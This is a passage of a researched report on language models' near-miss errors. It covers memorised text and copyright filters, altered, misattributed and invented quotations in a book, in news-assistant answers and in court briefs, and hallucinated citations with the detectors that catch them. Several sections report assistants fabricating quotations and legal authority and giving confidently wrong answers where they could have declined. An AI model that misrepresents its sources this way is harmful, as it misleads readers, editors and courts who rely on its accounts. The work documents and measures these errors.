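Edit distance can also exaggerate small differences. Llama 2 70B reproduced a passage from *Gulliver's Travels*, quoted in Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, with two extra commas and a semicolon in place of a full stop. These are three changes, but the edit distance was 5. Both texts had to be exactly 50 tokens long, so the extra commas left no room for the end of the passage in the model's version. The missing tokens probably account for the other two edits.

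Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that differences in punctuation and formatting put other clearly memorised passages over the five-edit limit. With Llama 2 70B and *Winnie the Pooh*, 889 passages counted as extractable by both edit distance and BLEU. Another 123 counted only by BLEU, mostly with differences in line breaks, punctuation style or minor word order. Six counted only by edit distance, including some with invented words or a changed verb.

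### What the models change

None of these studies counts the deviations by type, so they don't show what share are changes of punctuation, synonyms, omissions or wrong names. The printed examples are mostly very small:

| Text used for comparison | Model's version | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| whe Daisy | when Daisy | The text used for comparison has a typo |
| money— that | money—that | Different spacing in another copy |
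| honey-comb | honeycomb | Different edition, or modern spelling |
| get a big bang out of | get a big kick out of | The more usual idiom |

The first three may not be recall errors. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that some variation comes from training on several editions of a book, in which case a model could reproduce one edition perfectly and still differ from another. Checking this would require comparing the output with every edition the model might have been trained on.

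The last example, from Grok 3's copy of *The Catcher in the Rye*, is the only clear synonym among the four. "Get a kick out of" is the more common phrase, so general patterns of English may have outweighed the memory of this sentence, as may also have happened with "comments on" in the *Pale Fire* passage.

Models can also return to the original after a deviation. In one example from *Frankenstein*, Ahmed and colleagues' program joined six exact runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output into a passage of 141 matching words, so the model had departed from the book and returned to it five times. The surrounding words were evidently enough for it to resume the text despite its errors.

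Names may change less often than other words. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that several memorised outputs kept names, precise timelines and formatting with little deviation, but gives no counts for each kind of change. Researchers class an output as memorised only if it resembles the training text, so the examples might exclude passages in which the model changed many names or left out several sentences.

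A proper count would have to include these failures. Ahmed and colleagues have published full comparisons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output with *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, so someone could classify every difference for those two books.

### Comparison with text the model never saw

A match with training text isn't enough to show memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict text it wasn't trained on. In an extreme case, a capable model asked to repeat a pasted passage can copy it from the prompt, whether or not the passage was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026) that every claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training data.

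The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended, then checked whether it continued each passage exactly.

| Length of the continuation | Training passages continued exactly | Cautious estimate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The estimates for unseen passages are cautious because they count one more match than the researchers found. For 10 tokens, the estimate is about 24 percent of the rate for training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the researchers found one match among the 5,000 unseen passages (0.02 percent), and that passage contained text that was in the training data.

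When a test gives a probability rather than a yes or no, the same comparison can set the threshold. The researchers rank the passage they are testing among the unseen ones:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unseen passages)

If four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage being tested, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. If the tested passage were also unseen and otherwise similar to the rest, it would rank this high at most 0.5 percent of the time.

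For single books, the researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author that the model had not been trained on, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the model's training data. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most probable 50-token passage in each unseen book had a probability between about 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A training passage counts as memorised if its probability is above the threshold set by the paired book, even if the model would practically never produce it.

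By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear exactly within 100,000 attempts. Including near copies raised that figure to at least 18.7 percent. For another book, *Killer Instinct*, the researchers found almost no evidence of memorisation.

An even better comparison would use two versions of the same model, one trained with the passage and one without it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that do this. Retraining a model for every passage would take too much computation, so these studies leave out whole batches of text at once.

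The objection about predictable text does little to weaken the *Harry Potter* results, since each passage had to contain at least 100 matching words. It also doesn't seem to undermine the five-edit limit, because Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found no matches when they tested their method on 10,457 passages from a book that the Llama 2 models hadn't seen.

### Copyright and privacy filters

Some developers try to prevent memorised output by blocking exact copies of training text. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that made the model choose a different token whenever its next one would complete a ten-token sequence common in the training data. This stopped exact copying of those sequences, but the models often changed the spelling, spacing or punctuation, or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued with the memorised text.

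These near misses can occur even when the model remembers the passage well, because the filter blocks the right token and the next most probable one is often a close variant. In the three-word example, if a filter blocked "canary", the next most probable token would be "parrot".

Removing duplicates from the training data has a similar weakness, because programs that look for exact duplicates miss passages that differ by a few words. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted sequences in a model's training data and measured memorisation by how well a test could distinguish them from other sequences, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with identical copies and still 0.87 when ten copies each had four tokens replaced.

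A check that accepts only exact matches can miss most of the copying that matters for copyright, because a reader would hardly notice a changed comma or an occasional synonym in a copied chapter. The method of counting may also affect court cases. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two US lawsuits decided by the time they wrote, both judges said the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

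The number of edits can be a poor guide to privacy harm. If a model reproduces someone's address and phone number with one comma missing, it has revealed both. If it changes one digit of the phone number, the edit distance is also 1, but the number is wrong. A privacy check therefore has to examine the sensitive details separately from the text around them.

Loosening the threshold catches more near copies but also more coincidences and stock phrases. OLMo 2 reproduced one supposedly unseen Wikipedia passage about how a Philippine province elects its board. About 80 other pages share its wording, so the model had probably memorised it, but blocking such text would not protect anyone's privacy. A filter that blocked every ten-token match would stop many sentences that the model could have written without seeing the source. It is safer to require a long passage, allow a few edits, and set the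 limit by testing the filter on unseen text of the same kind.

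## Altered quotations in published work

One changed word in a quotation can misreport the speaker, because readers take the words between quotation marks to be exact. A synonym or a changed comma does little harm when a model recites a memorised chapter. In 2025 and 2026, faulty quotations from language models appeared in a book, in answers about the news and in court filings. Journalists or judges checked many of them against the original source.

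### The Future of Truth

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum, who directs a media non-profit, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. A week later, the New York Times reported that it contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations. The article, which the Miami Herald ran as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, covers only the sections the Times reviewed. Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as he mentioned in the book's acknowledgments.

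In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) gives the total as 26 and describes how they survived five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He writes that AI errors were easy to catch at first, such as dead links, false document numbers and quotations with no source, but some errors that read smoothly got through. He also says AI "fixed" some of the quotations during the 15 months of editing.

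This explanation fits some of the published examples better than others. The philosopher Lee McIntyre did call efforts to undermine truth "a form of ideological supremacy", but he never said the rest of the book's quotation, about falsehood displacing truth as a "societal value". A tool polishing a genuine quotation could easily have added that. But the technology journalist Kara Swisher told the Times that she never said the words the book attributes to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* aren't in it and are also wrong. An editing tool could have produced these only by replacing nearly all of the original wording.

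Earlier drafts could show which explanation is right in each case. If a draft contains the correct wording, somebody or something changed it later. If the quotation was already wrong when it entered the manuscript, the error came from the research.

### Altered, misattributed and invented quotations

A quotation can be a near miss only if it has an original. Altered quotations have one, and so do genuine quotations attributed to the wrong speaker. The words attributed to Swisher may sound like something a technology journalist would say, but there is no correct version to compare them with.

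The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives examples of all three. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.) In May and June 2025, journalists asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, then compared the quotations in the answers with the cited sources.

One question was why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite trade union, but changed almost every phrase:

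| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| The bottom line is that | (left out) |
| our members can't afford to have | Our members cannot withstand |
| savage pay cuts | drastic pay reductions |
| of up to £8,000 | of up to £8,000 |
| with no mitigation | without any compensation |

The result is close to the original in meaning but far in edit distance, like the paraphrase that Llama-2-7b wrote with its token heads disabled. A model that knew only the gist of the dispute might also have mentioned union members, pay cuts and £8,000. The quotation's last phrase is better evidence that Graham's sentence influenced the output, because a model would be less likely to guess it. It also changes the meaning most, since mitigation could include phasing in the cuts, while compensation suggests money.

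The same answer quoted a spokesperson for Birmingham City Council, but the journalists couldn't find that quotation anywhere. It reads as naturally as Graham's quotation, so a reader couldn't tell which of the two was based on a real one.

A model can also alter a quotation by misplacing the quotation marks. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described US tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the word "stupid" in quotation marks. The journalist who checked ChatGPT's answer thought the mistake probably came from these reports.

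In another answer, ChatGPT attributed an accurate quotation to the wrong person. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT credited the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the source it cited named Svyrydenko. Zelensky is from the same government and far better known, so this could be a case of overshadowing, as when DeepSeek-V3 credited someone who wrote a more famous paper on scaling laws. Nobody has tested that explanation here.

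Rosenbaum's book contains a milder error of this kind. It quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, and cites her book *Artificial Unintelligence* as the source, but she said the words in a radio interview.

### How often quotations go wrong

The EBU and BBC found significant problems with direct quotations in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that contained them. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which implies about 11 percent for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. Their report doesn't give separate rates for altered wording, quotations attributed to the wrong speaker, and invented quotations, so the share of near misses is unknown.

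An earlier BBC study found a similar figure, but it counted quotations instead of answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13 percent of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the article. An answer with several quotations is more likely to contain a faulty one. If each answer in the later study had three quotations, and errors were independent, a rate of 12 percent per answer would mean that about 4 percent of the quotations were faulty. However, the later study's figure excludes problems that the journalists considered minor, which might include a changed word or two.

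These rates are for models that are now more than a year old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Newer audits measure factual accuracy, and their results depend heavily on the test. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the best of six chatbots correctly answered 95.6 percent of multiple-choice questions about the day's news in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error. Neither figure is a good guide to how accurately chatbots quote, and the multiple-choice test didn't involve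 writing any quotations.

Current models probably do better than the 2025 figures when they are given the full text, as Claude Opus 5 did with the medical guidelines. An assistant that searches the web may see only part of an article, or may fill in a quotation from memory.

Assistants have also struggled with the reverse task, finding the source of a genuine quotation. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools. They took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

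The researchers concluded that all eight tools were bad at citing news. When the tools couldn't identify an article, they tended to give a wrong or speculative answer instead of declining to answer, and the paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools made up links, and others cited a copy of the article on another site, which is a near miss because only the publisher is wrong.

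### False quotations from real court decisions

A false quotation can closely resemble real law, as in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case about website cursors. The US District Court for the District of Kansas examined a brief that one of Lexos's lawyers had written with the help of ChatGPT. Lexos had accused Overstock of infringing its patents, and Overstock wanted the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of the patent term "cursor image". Lexos therefore needed decisions that excused such a mistake.

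The court listed eleven problems in the brief. In six, the brief quoted words that don't appear in the real decisions it cited. In another, it used a genuine quotation that came from a different decision. Only one involved both a nonexistent case and a nonexistent quotation. In the other three, the brief cited real decisions that don't support its argument.

One of the six false quotations cited *Liquid Dynamics Corp. v. Vaughan Co.*, a 2006 decision. The brief quoted the decision as saying that courts shouldn't exclude an expert simply for applying an incorrect definition of a patent term, but that sentence doesn't exist. The decision does discuss an expert who relied on an incorrect definition, but the court upheld the exclusion of that expert's evidence. The quotation is therefore on the right subject but says nearly the opposite of what the court decided, and a measure that mainly detects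 shared topics would score it as close.

The real quotation with the wrong source is a clearer near miss. The brief took a well-known passage about "vigorous cross-examination" from *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court's leading decision on expert evidence, and attributed it to *United States v. Rodriguez-Felix*, a decision of the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Kansas court. The Kansas court noted that the statement of law was correct. Overshadowing would be an odd explanation, because the model credited famous words to a less famous source. The error may have happened because the brief needed support from that appeals court.

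One of the lawyer's prompts to ChatGPT helps explain why the quotations suited the argument so well. It told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's position, with supporting case law. Because the prompt fixed the conclusion, a model that followed it would produce words to support that conclusion, whether or not any court had written them.

Removing the quotation marks repairs an altered quotation only if the remaining sentence is true. McIntyre said that the words in Rosenbaum's book would probably have been acceptable as a description of his work. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), by contrast, lawyers corrected an AI-assisted brief by deleting quotation marks but left false statements of law in place. The corrected brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for an idea about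 the financial interests of company fiduciaries that doesn't appear in that decision. The court later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay $2,500 but didn't penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

### Why editors miss them

Five lawyers signed the Lexos brief. One of them, a local lawyer with 25 years of experience in that court, read all of it on the day it was due. He told the court that none of the quotations or citations drew his attention, so he didn't check them. In an earlier draft for the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation and corrected it after looking up the decision.

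Rosenbaum's editors and proofreaders also challenged citations, and the errors people caught were dead links and missing sources, which are visible on the page or take one click to find. An altered quotation looks complete, so a reader can detect it only by comparing it with the original.

An altered quotation also fits the text around it. Writers use quotations to support a point, so an editor has no reason to suspect a version that supports the point slightly better. The quotation only has to match the editor's idea of the speaker, which may be vague. Barrett objected that she would never describe emotions as reactions, and Swisher thought her supposed words sounded stiff. They could tell at once that the quotations were wrong, but an editor would have to know their work very well to notice.

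Editors have to compare every quotation with its source after the last edit, because a check in the second round won't catch a change that an AI tool makes in the fourth.

Published misquotations are a poor sample of the errors that models make, because editors catch obvious errors more often than plausible ones. Suppose a model produces 100 faulty quotations, 50 obviously wrong and 50 plausible. If editors catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the plausible ones, 5 obvious and 40 plausible errors reach print. Plausible errors then make up 89 percent of the published errors, compared with half of the model's original errors.

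### Quoting by reference

One way to prevent altered wording is to stop the model from writing quotations at all. In quoting by reference, the model points to a passage in a source, and an ordinary program inserts the text. Suppose a reporter wants to quote from the minutes of a council meeting. The program first divides the minutes into numbered sentences:

| Number | Speaker | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
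| 41 | Okafor | The bridge is safe for cars. |
| 42 | Okafor | It is not safe for lorries. |
| 43 | Lind | I would close it tomorrow. |

The model receives the minutes with each sentence numbered and drafts the article. Where a quotation belongs, it writes only a marker with a sentence number, and the program replaces the marker with that sentence from the stored minutes. The program must also reject any quotation marks the model writes itself, or the model could still invent a quotation elsewhere. Decoding methods that allow only tokens that continue the source have a similar aim, but the model still produces the quotation token by token.

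Quoting by reference guarantees that the wording matches the stored source, including any mistakes in it, but the model can still choose the wrong passage. If the model writes that Okafor defended the bridge and points to sentence 41, the quotation is exact but misleading without sentence 42. If it attributes sentence 43 to Okafor, it names the wrong speaker.

With minutes like these, the program could insert the speaker's name along with the sentence. This is harder with a news article, which may quote several people in one paragraph, or a court decision, which may quote earlier decisions and the losing side's arguments.

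The editing tool for coding agents described in the section on exact copying works in much the same way, and it can also pick the wrong passage.

*TimeStampEval* tested whether models could find a quotation in a transcript, which is in effect the pointing step of quoting by reference on its own. It found off-by-one errors, which in quoting by reference would insert an exact copy of a neighbouring sentence. An editor could easily miss the mistake because the sentence would probably be on the same topic, and a check of the wording wouldn't catch it.

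The method would have prevented the changes to Graham's words, because the program would have inserted the sentence from the BBC article. It would also have blocked the quotation attributed to Swisher, since no source contains it. ChatGPT could still have credited Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky. In the Lexos brief, the model would have had to point to a real passage to quote *Liquid Dynamics*, but it could still have misdescribed the ruling in its own words.

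The method also requires the source document, so if a model recalls a quotation only from its weights, a search has to find the document first.

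## References that are almost right

A reference to a research paper gives the title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference that published it) and often a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a single publication. A language model can get some of these fields right and others wrong. Public databases record the correct values, so anyone can check exactly which fields are wrong.

### Computing-education papers from 2021 to 2026

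A study released in September 2026 did this for computing-education research. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) started from the complete records of the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research. They took the 113,588 references in 5,225 papers from the field published between 2021 and April 2026.

A small language model split each reference into fields, and a program searched for the cited work among the library's 723,930 publications, first by DOI, then by title, and finally by the longest run of significant words shared with a title. The program linked 39,620 references to a publication and left 73,968 unmatched. Most of these are probably harmless, since people also cite books, websites and papers from other publishers.

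The researchers then selected 464 suspicious references for a manual search:

- 225 came from the matched group. The program had flagged 1,278 references whose authors differed from the library's record. The researchers discarded those that it had linked to the wrong work, sorted the remaining 828, and found an error in the author list of 225.
- 239 came from the unmatched group. In this group, 904 references seemed to cite a computing-education venue, and for 239 of those another database, Semantic Scholar, had no matching title.

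They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record of it and it contained demonstrably false information. A missing author or venue wasn't enough. Just 30 of the 464 met this standard.

| Year of the citing paper | Hallucinated references | Papers containing them |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 |
| 2026 (to 1 April) | 17 | 7 |

All 17 such references from 2026 were in the proceedings of one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, where 2.3 percent of that year's papers contained at least one. The Symposium's 2025 proceedings had three. Counting affected papers is safer than counting references, because the references tend to cluster. One 2025 paper from another conference contained seven. The number of affected Symposium papers rose from three in 2025 to seven in 2026, which could partly be chance.

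But larger audits show the same trend. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit published in *The Lancet*, which found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

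Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues found, 13 matched no real work. One of these credited a 2020 paper to "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", a garbled version of the name of one of the study's researchers. The other 17 had real titles but false details. At least some of the authors were wrong in all 17, and all of them were wrong in ten.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers searched. They selected matched references whose authors looked wrong, so they would probably have missed one with the right title and authors but an invented venue. Because people identify papers by title, a reference that gave a real paper's authors, venue and year but garbled its title would look entirely invented and could easily have ended up among the 13. The total is also an undercount, since the researchers didn't examine the roughly 73,000 unmatched references to other venues.

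### One reference, field by field

One of the 17 cites a 2023 paper called "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" and names David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox as its authors. The paper exists, but other people wrote it. The three are prominent in computing education, the paper's field, but they published nothing together that year.

The table shows each field of this reference alongside how often models get that field right. The first set of figures comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, in which Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics without letting them search. The second comes from *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, in which Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and let them search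 the web for the rest.

| Field | "Programming Is Hard" reference | Qwen2.5-32B, no search | Three models with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Right | 40% | 81% |
| Authors | All wrong | 13% | 80% |
| Venue | Right | 39% | 88% |
| Year | Right | 41% | 88% |
| DOI | Right | 54% | 76% |

Without search, all nine models were least accurate on the author field. The high DOI figure for Qwen2.5-32B is unusual, since the other eight models got 6 to 30 percent of DOIs right when asked for the same number of references. It may also be too high, because the checking program looked up references by DOI first. If a model attached a real DOI to the wrong title, the program would have found the DOI's own paper and might have counted the DOI as correct. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked for the DOIs of 50 publications left 38 blank and got the other 12 wrong.

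With search, author names no longer stand out, partly because the prompt already contained the first author's name. The 80 percent figure is for getting every surname right, and it rose to 91 percent when Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname. Many of the titles marked wrong differed only slightly in form.

The three models got 83.6 percent of fields right but only 50.9 percent of entries completely right. In 65 percent of the faulty entries, only one or two fields were wrong. For example, Gemini 3 Flash cited a well-known 2012 paper correctly except for the pages, which it gave as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The range is the right length but starts nine pages too early. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model recalled the paper's length but not its starting page. But the wrong range ends on the page before the right one begins, so it could also belong to the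 preceding paper, or to an edition with different page numbers.

In 14 entries, the model mostly described a different real paper. GPT-5 replaced one cancer study with another by the same first author, from the same year and on the same disease. The volume, issue and page numbers were consistent with the wrong paper's journal, so GPT-5 seems to have recalled that paper accurately.

### Why the authors go wrong

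Author names are harder to guess than titles. The title of a paper on teaching programming consists mostly of words the topic makes likely, but the topic doesn't determine who wrote the paper. A list of authors also gives a model several chances to make a mistake, as a long list of numbers does.

Models probably also recall a reference more accurately when their training data mention the paper more often. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no paper. Among the 81 references to papers Niimi could confirm, similarity to the true record rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). The model recalled titles and first authors of less-cited papers, but recalled venues and numbers only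 for papers with many more citations. This fits the idea that models make more errors in the later names of an author list. However, a reference can score high on similarity even when many of its details are wrong. One with invented co-authors, journal and page numbers scored 0.80 out of 1.

When a model hasn't learned who wrote a paper, it is most likely to name people who publish a lot on the topic. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, found that real people credited in hallucinated references tend to be more productive and more highly cited. Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox fit this pattern, which could come from guessing or from overshadowing.

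Chen and colleagues partly tested the mechanism in Qwen2.5-32B by training probes to distinguish wrong fields from right ones. Each probe was given a wrong and a right example to rank, so chance was 50 percent. Probes ranked them correctly 81 to 92 percent of the time for the field they were trained on, but only 46 to 59 percent for other fields. So the model seems to represent author errors differently from year errors.

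They then looked for neurons (units in the MLP layers) whose activity predicted errors. Switching off the 78 neurons linked to wrong authors raised author accuracy from 17.5 to 23.7 percent, and multiplying their activity by four lowered it to 8.5 percent. Switching off random neurons lowered it slightly, to 15.3 percent. Each figure is based on about 100 references, so the improvement is around six references.

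The experiment suggests that certain neurons contribute to wrong author names, but it doesn't explain why names fail more often than titles. None of these studies varied the possible causes directly. Researchers could do so by training a small model on invented references, as others have done with invented biographies, and varying how many authors each reference has and how often it appears.

### Altering real references on purpose

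To test a detector, researchers need many faulty references with known errors. Collecting these by hand is slow, so two groups made them by altering real references.

For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 2,500 faulty references and mixed them with 3,586 correct ones. They changed the title in 1,000 of the faulty references, by rephrasing it, replacing a technical term or inventing a new title on the same topic. They added, removed, altered or replaced authors in another 1,000, and changed the venue, year or identifier in the last 500. They also collected 467 faulty references that occurred naturally in papers, along with 2,889 correct ones.

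The table shows the percentage of faulty references each detector caught and the percentage of correct references it wrongly flagged. GPTZero is a commercial detection service, and CiteAudit is the researchers' own system, which searches the web and scholarly databases.

| Detector | Altered: caught | Altered: false alarms | Natural: caught | Natural: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 0 | 78 | 48 |
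| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 94 | 75 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 14 | 75 | 14 |
| GPTZero | 72 | 17 | 72 | 47 |
| CiteAudit | 97 | 4 | 95 | 5 |

Shi and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of faulty references a model flags with the share of flagged references that are actually faulty. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.955 on the altered set to 0.331 on the natural one. F1 also falls when faulty references are rarer, as they are in the natural set. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.571, although it flagged the same percentage of faulty references and the same percentage of correct ones in both sets.

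The researchers argue that their alterations resemble natural errors because GPTZero caught the same share of each. But GPTZero wrongly flagged 17 percent of correct references in the altered set and 47 percent in the natural set, and GPT-5.2 went from flagging none to flagging nearly half. The correct references in the altered set came from tidy database entries, while those in the natural set came from papers, where formatting varies. A detector that does well on database entries may therefore be unusable on references from papers.

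Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by severity in *CITECHECK*. They started with 982 physics references, left 356 unchanged, and had GPT-4o-mini alter the rest. In 300, it made one to three small changes, such as to an author, the year or the DOI, and kept the title mostly intact. It turned the other 326 into references to nonexistent papers on related topics. Their system, CiteCheck, searches scholarly databases for the closest real paper, and a language model then compares that paper with the reference. The table gives F1 as a percentage, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for comparison.

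| Detector | Slight changes | Full inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 58.2 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search | 74.3 | 91.6 |
| CiteCheck | 81.7 | 98.3 |

Fully invented references were easier to catch because a search finds nothing similar. When a reference is only slightly changed, the search finds the intended paper, and the detector still has to decide whether the difference is an error or an acceptable variant. When CiteCheck ran without its web search, which looks for papers that the databases miss, its accuracy fell most on slightly changed references.

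The test set probably exaggerates the gap. The instructions for slight changes allowed GPT-4o-mini to add or remove a middle initial, which many people wouldn't consider an error. The instructions for full inventions required a made-up name in the title, such as the "HelioTrace Method", which makes a fake easier to recognise.

Neither set has the same mix of errors as published papers. Shi and colleagues usually changed only one kind of field. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an analysis of 100 hallucinated references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. Every one had several wrong fields. In the computing-education study, too, most hallucinated references had more than one suspicious detail. A detector could therefore do better on hallucinated references in published papers than on references with a single alteration. But single errors are common when models search the web, so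 a detector should be tested on both kinds.

### Errors that people make

People made mistakes in references long before language models existed. They misspell names, get the year wrong, and copy references from other papers without reading the original. To argue that models have made things worse, we need to know how common these mistakes were before.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security venues. Their software flagged 2,530, and a team of 16 people confirmed that 739 of these were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. The earlier average is a rough baseline for human authors, but it includes two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the true human rate may be lower.

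Zhao and colleagues instead take the rate of unmatched titles before language models and subtract it from the later rate. This removes the effect of human error and database gaps, as long as both stay steady. They still estimate about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 across four large collections of papers.

The kinds of error also differ. Most of the ordinary author errors in the computing-education papers were omissions. One reference lists Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach but leaves out Huang and Liu. That is careless, but it doesn't credit anyone with work they didn't do. The strict definition excluded such errors, and no reference met it in four years of papers before 2025, so people seem rarely to replace a whole list of authors with famous names.

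Machine errors are more likely to reach print when authors and reviewers don't check references carefully. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5 percent of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7 percent of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

### Strict and lenient matching

GhostCite's software compares only titles. It accepts a reference if its title is more than 90 percent similar to a real paper's title, based on edit distance. This works well for finding references to papers that don't exist, which is what Xu and colleagues wanted. Only 0.4 percent of references to real papers scored 90 percent or less, compared with 50.3 percent of references written by models.

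But the "Programming Is Hard" reference would pass, since its title is correct. A slightly wrong title would pass too. Changing "AI" to "LLM" in the full title, which ends in "AI Code Generation", takes three edits in over 100 characters and leaves the two titles about 97 percent similar.

Requiring every field to match can wrongly flag references as errors. Denny and colleagues sorted 828 references with apparent author discrepancies. Of these, 188 were valid variants, and in another 229 the error was in the library's own data rather than the printed reference. For example, the database had turned the name "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".

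As a compromise, CiteAudit requires the title to match word for word, apart from punctuation and capitals, but accepts shortened author lists if the surnames agree. It also allows the year to differ by up to two if the paper first appeared as a preprint. The table shows how each rule would treat some typical cases.

| Reference | Similar title only | Every field identical | CiteAudit's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
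| Correct, with "et al." for the later authors | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Correct, with the year of the preprint | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Real title, all authors wrong | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| One word of a long title changed | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two authors missing from the middle of the list | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Everything right except the pages | Passes | Fails | Passes |

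Only the first two references should pass, so the compromise still lets the last two errors through. A program could report which fields differ, instead of just pass or fail, and let the author decide.

Another approach is to replace the fields instead of judging them, much as quoting by reference replaces the model's wording with the source's. Rao and Callison-Burch had a program look up each paper in a database and told the model to copy the details from there. The share of completely correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. The lookup repaired 58 percent of the entries with one or two wrong fields, but only two of the 14 in which the model had described a different paper.

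### Real papers that don't support the claim

A reference can be correct in every field and still mislead, because the paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Suppose an article states that pair programming improves exam results and cites a real study that found no effect. CiteCheck would accept the reference, since it checks only whether the paper exists and whether the details are right. The lawyers' brief in the Lexos case also cited real decisions that didn't support its argument.

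People made this kind of error before ChatGPT too. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study of computing-education papers, which found that authors sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of the work they cited. To find such errors, somebody has to read the cited paper and compare it with the claim.

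## Detecting and auditing errors that resemble the truth

Comparing every claim with its source by hand is slow, so it would help to automate the comparison. Many AI systems search for documents and have a language model answer from them, so a program can compare the answer with those documents. The check that takes the least compute measures how similar the two texts are, but it is poor at finding near misses because they also resemble the truth.

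### Scoring answers by similarity

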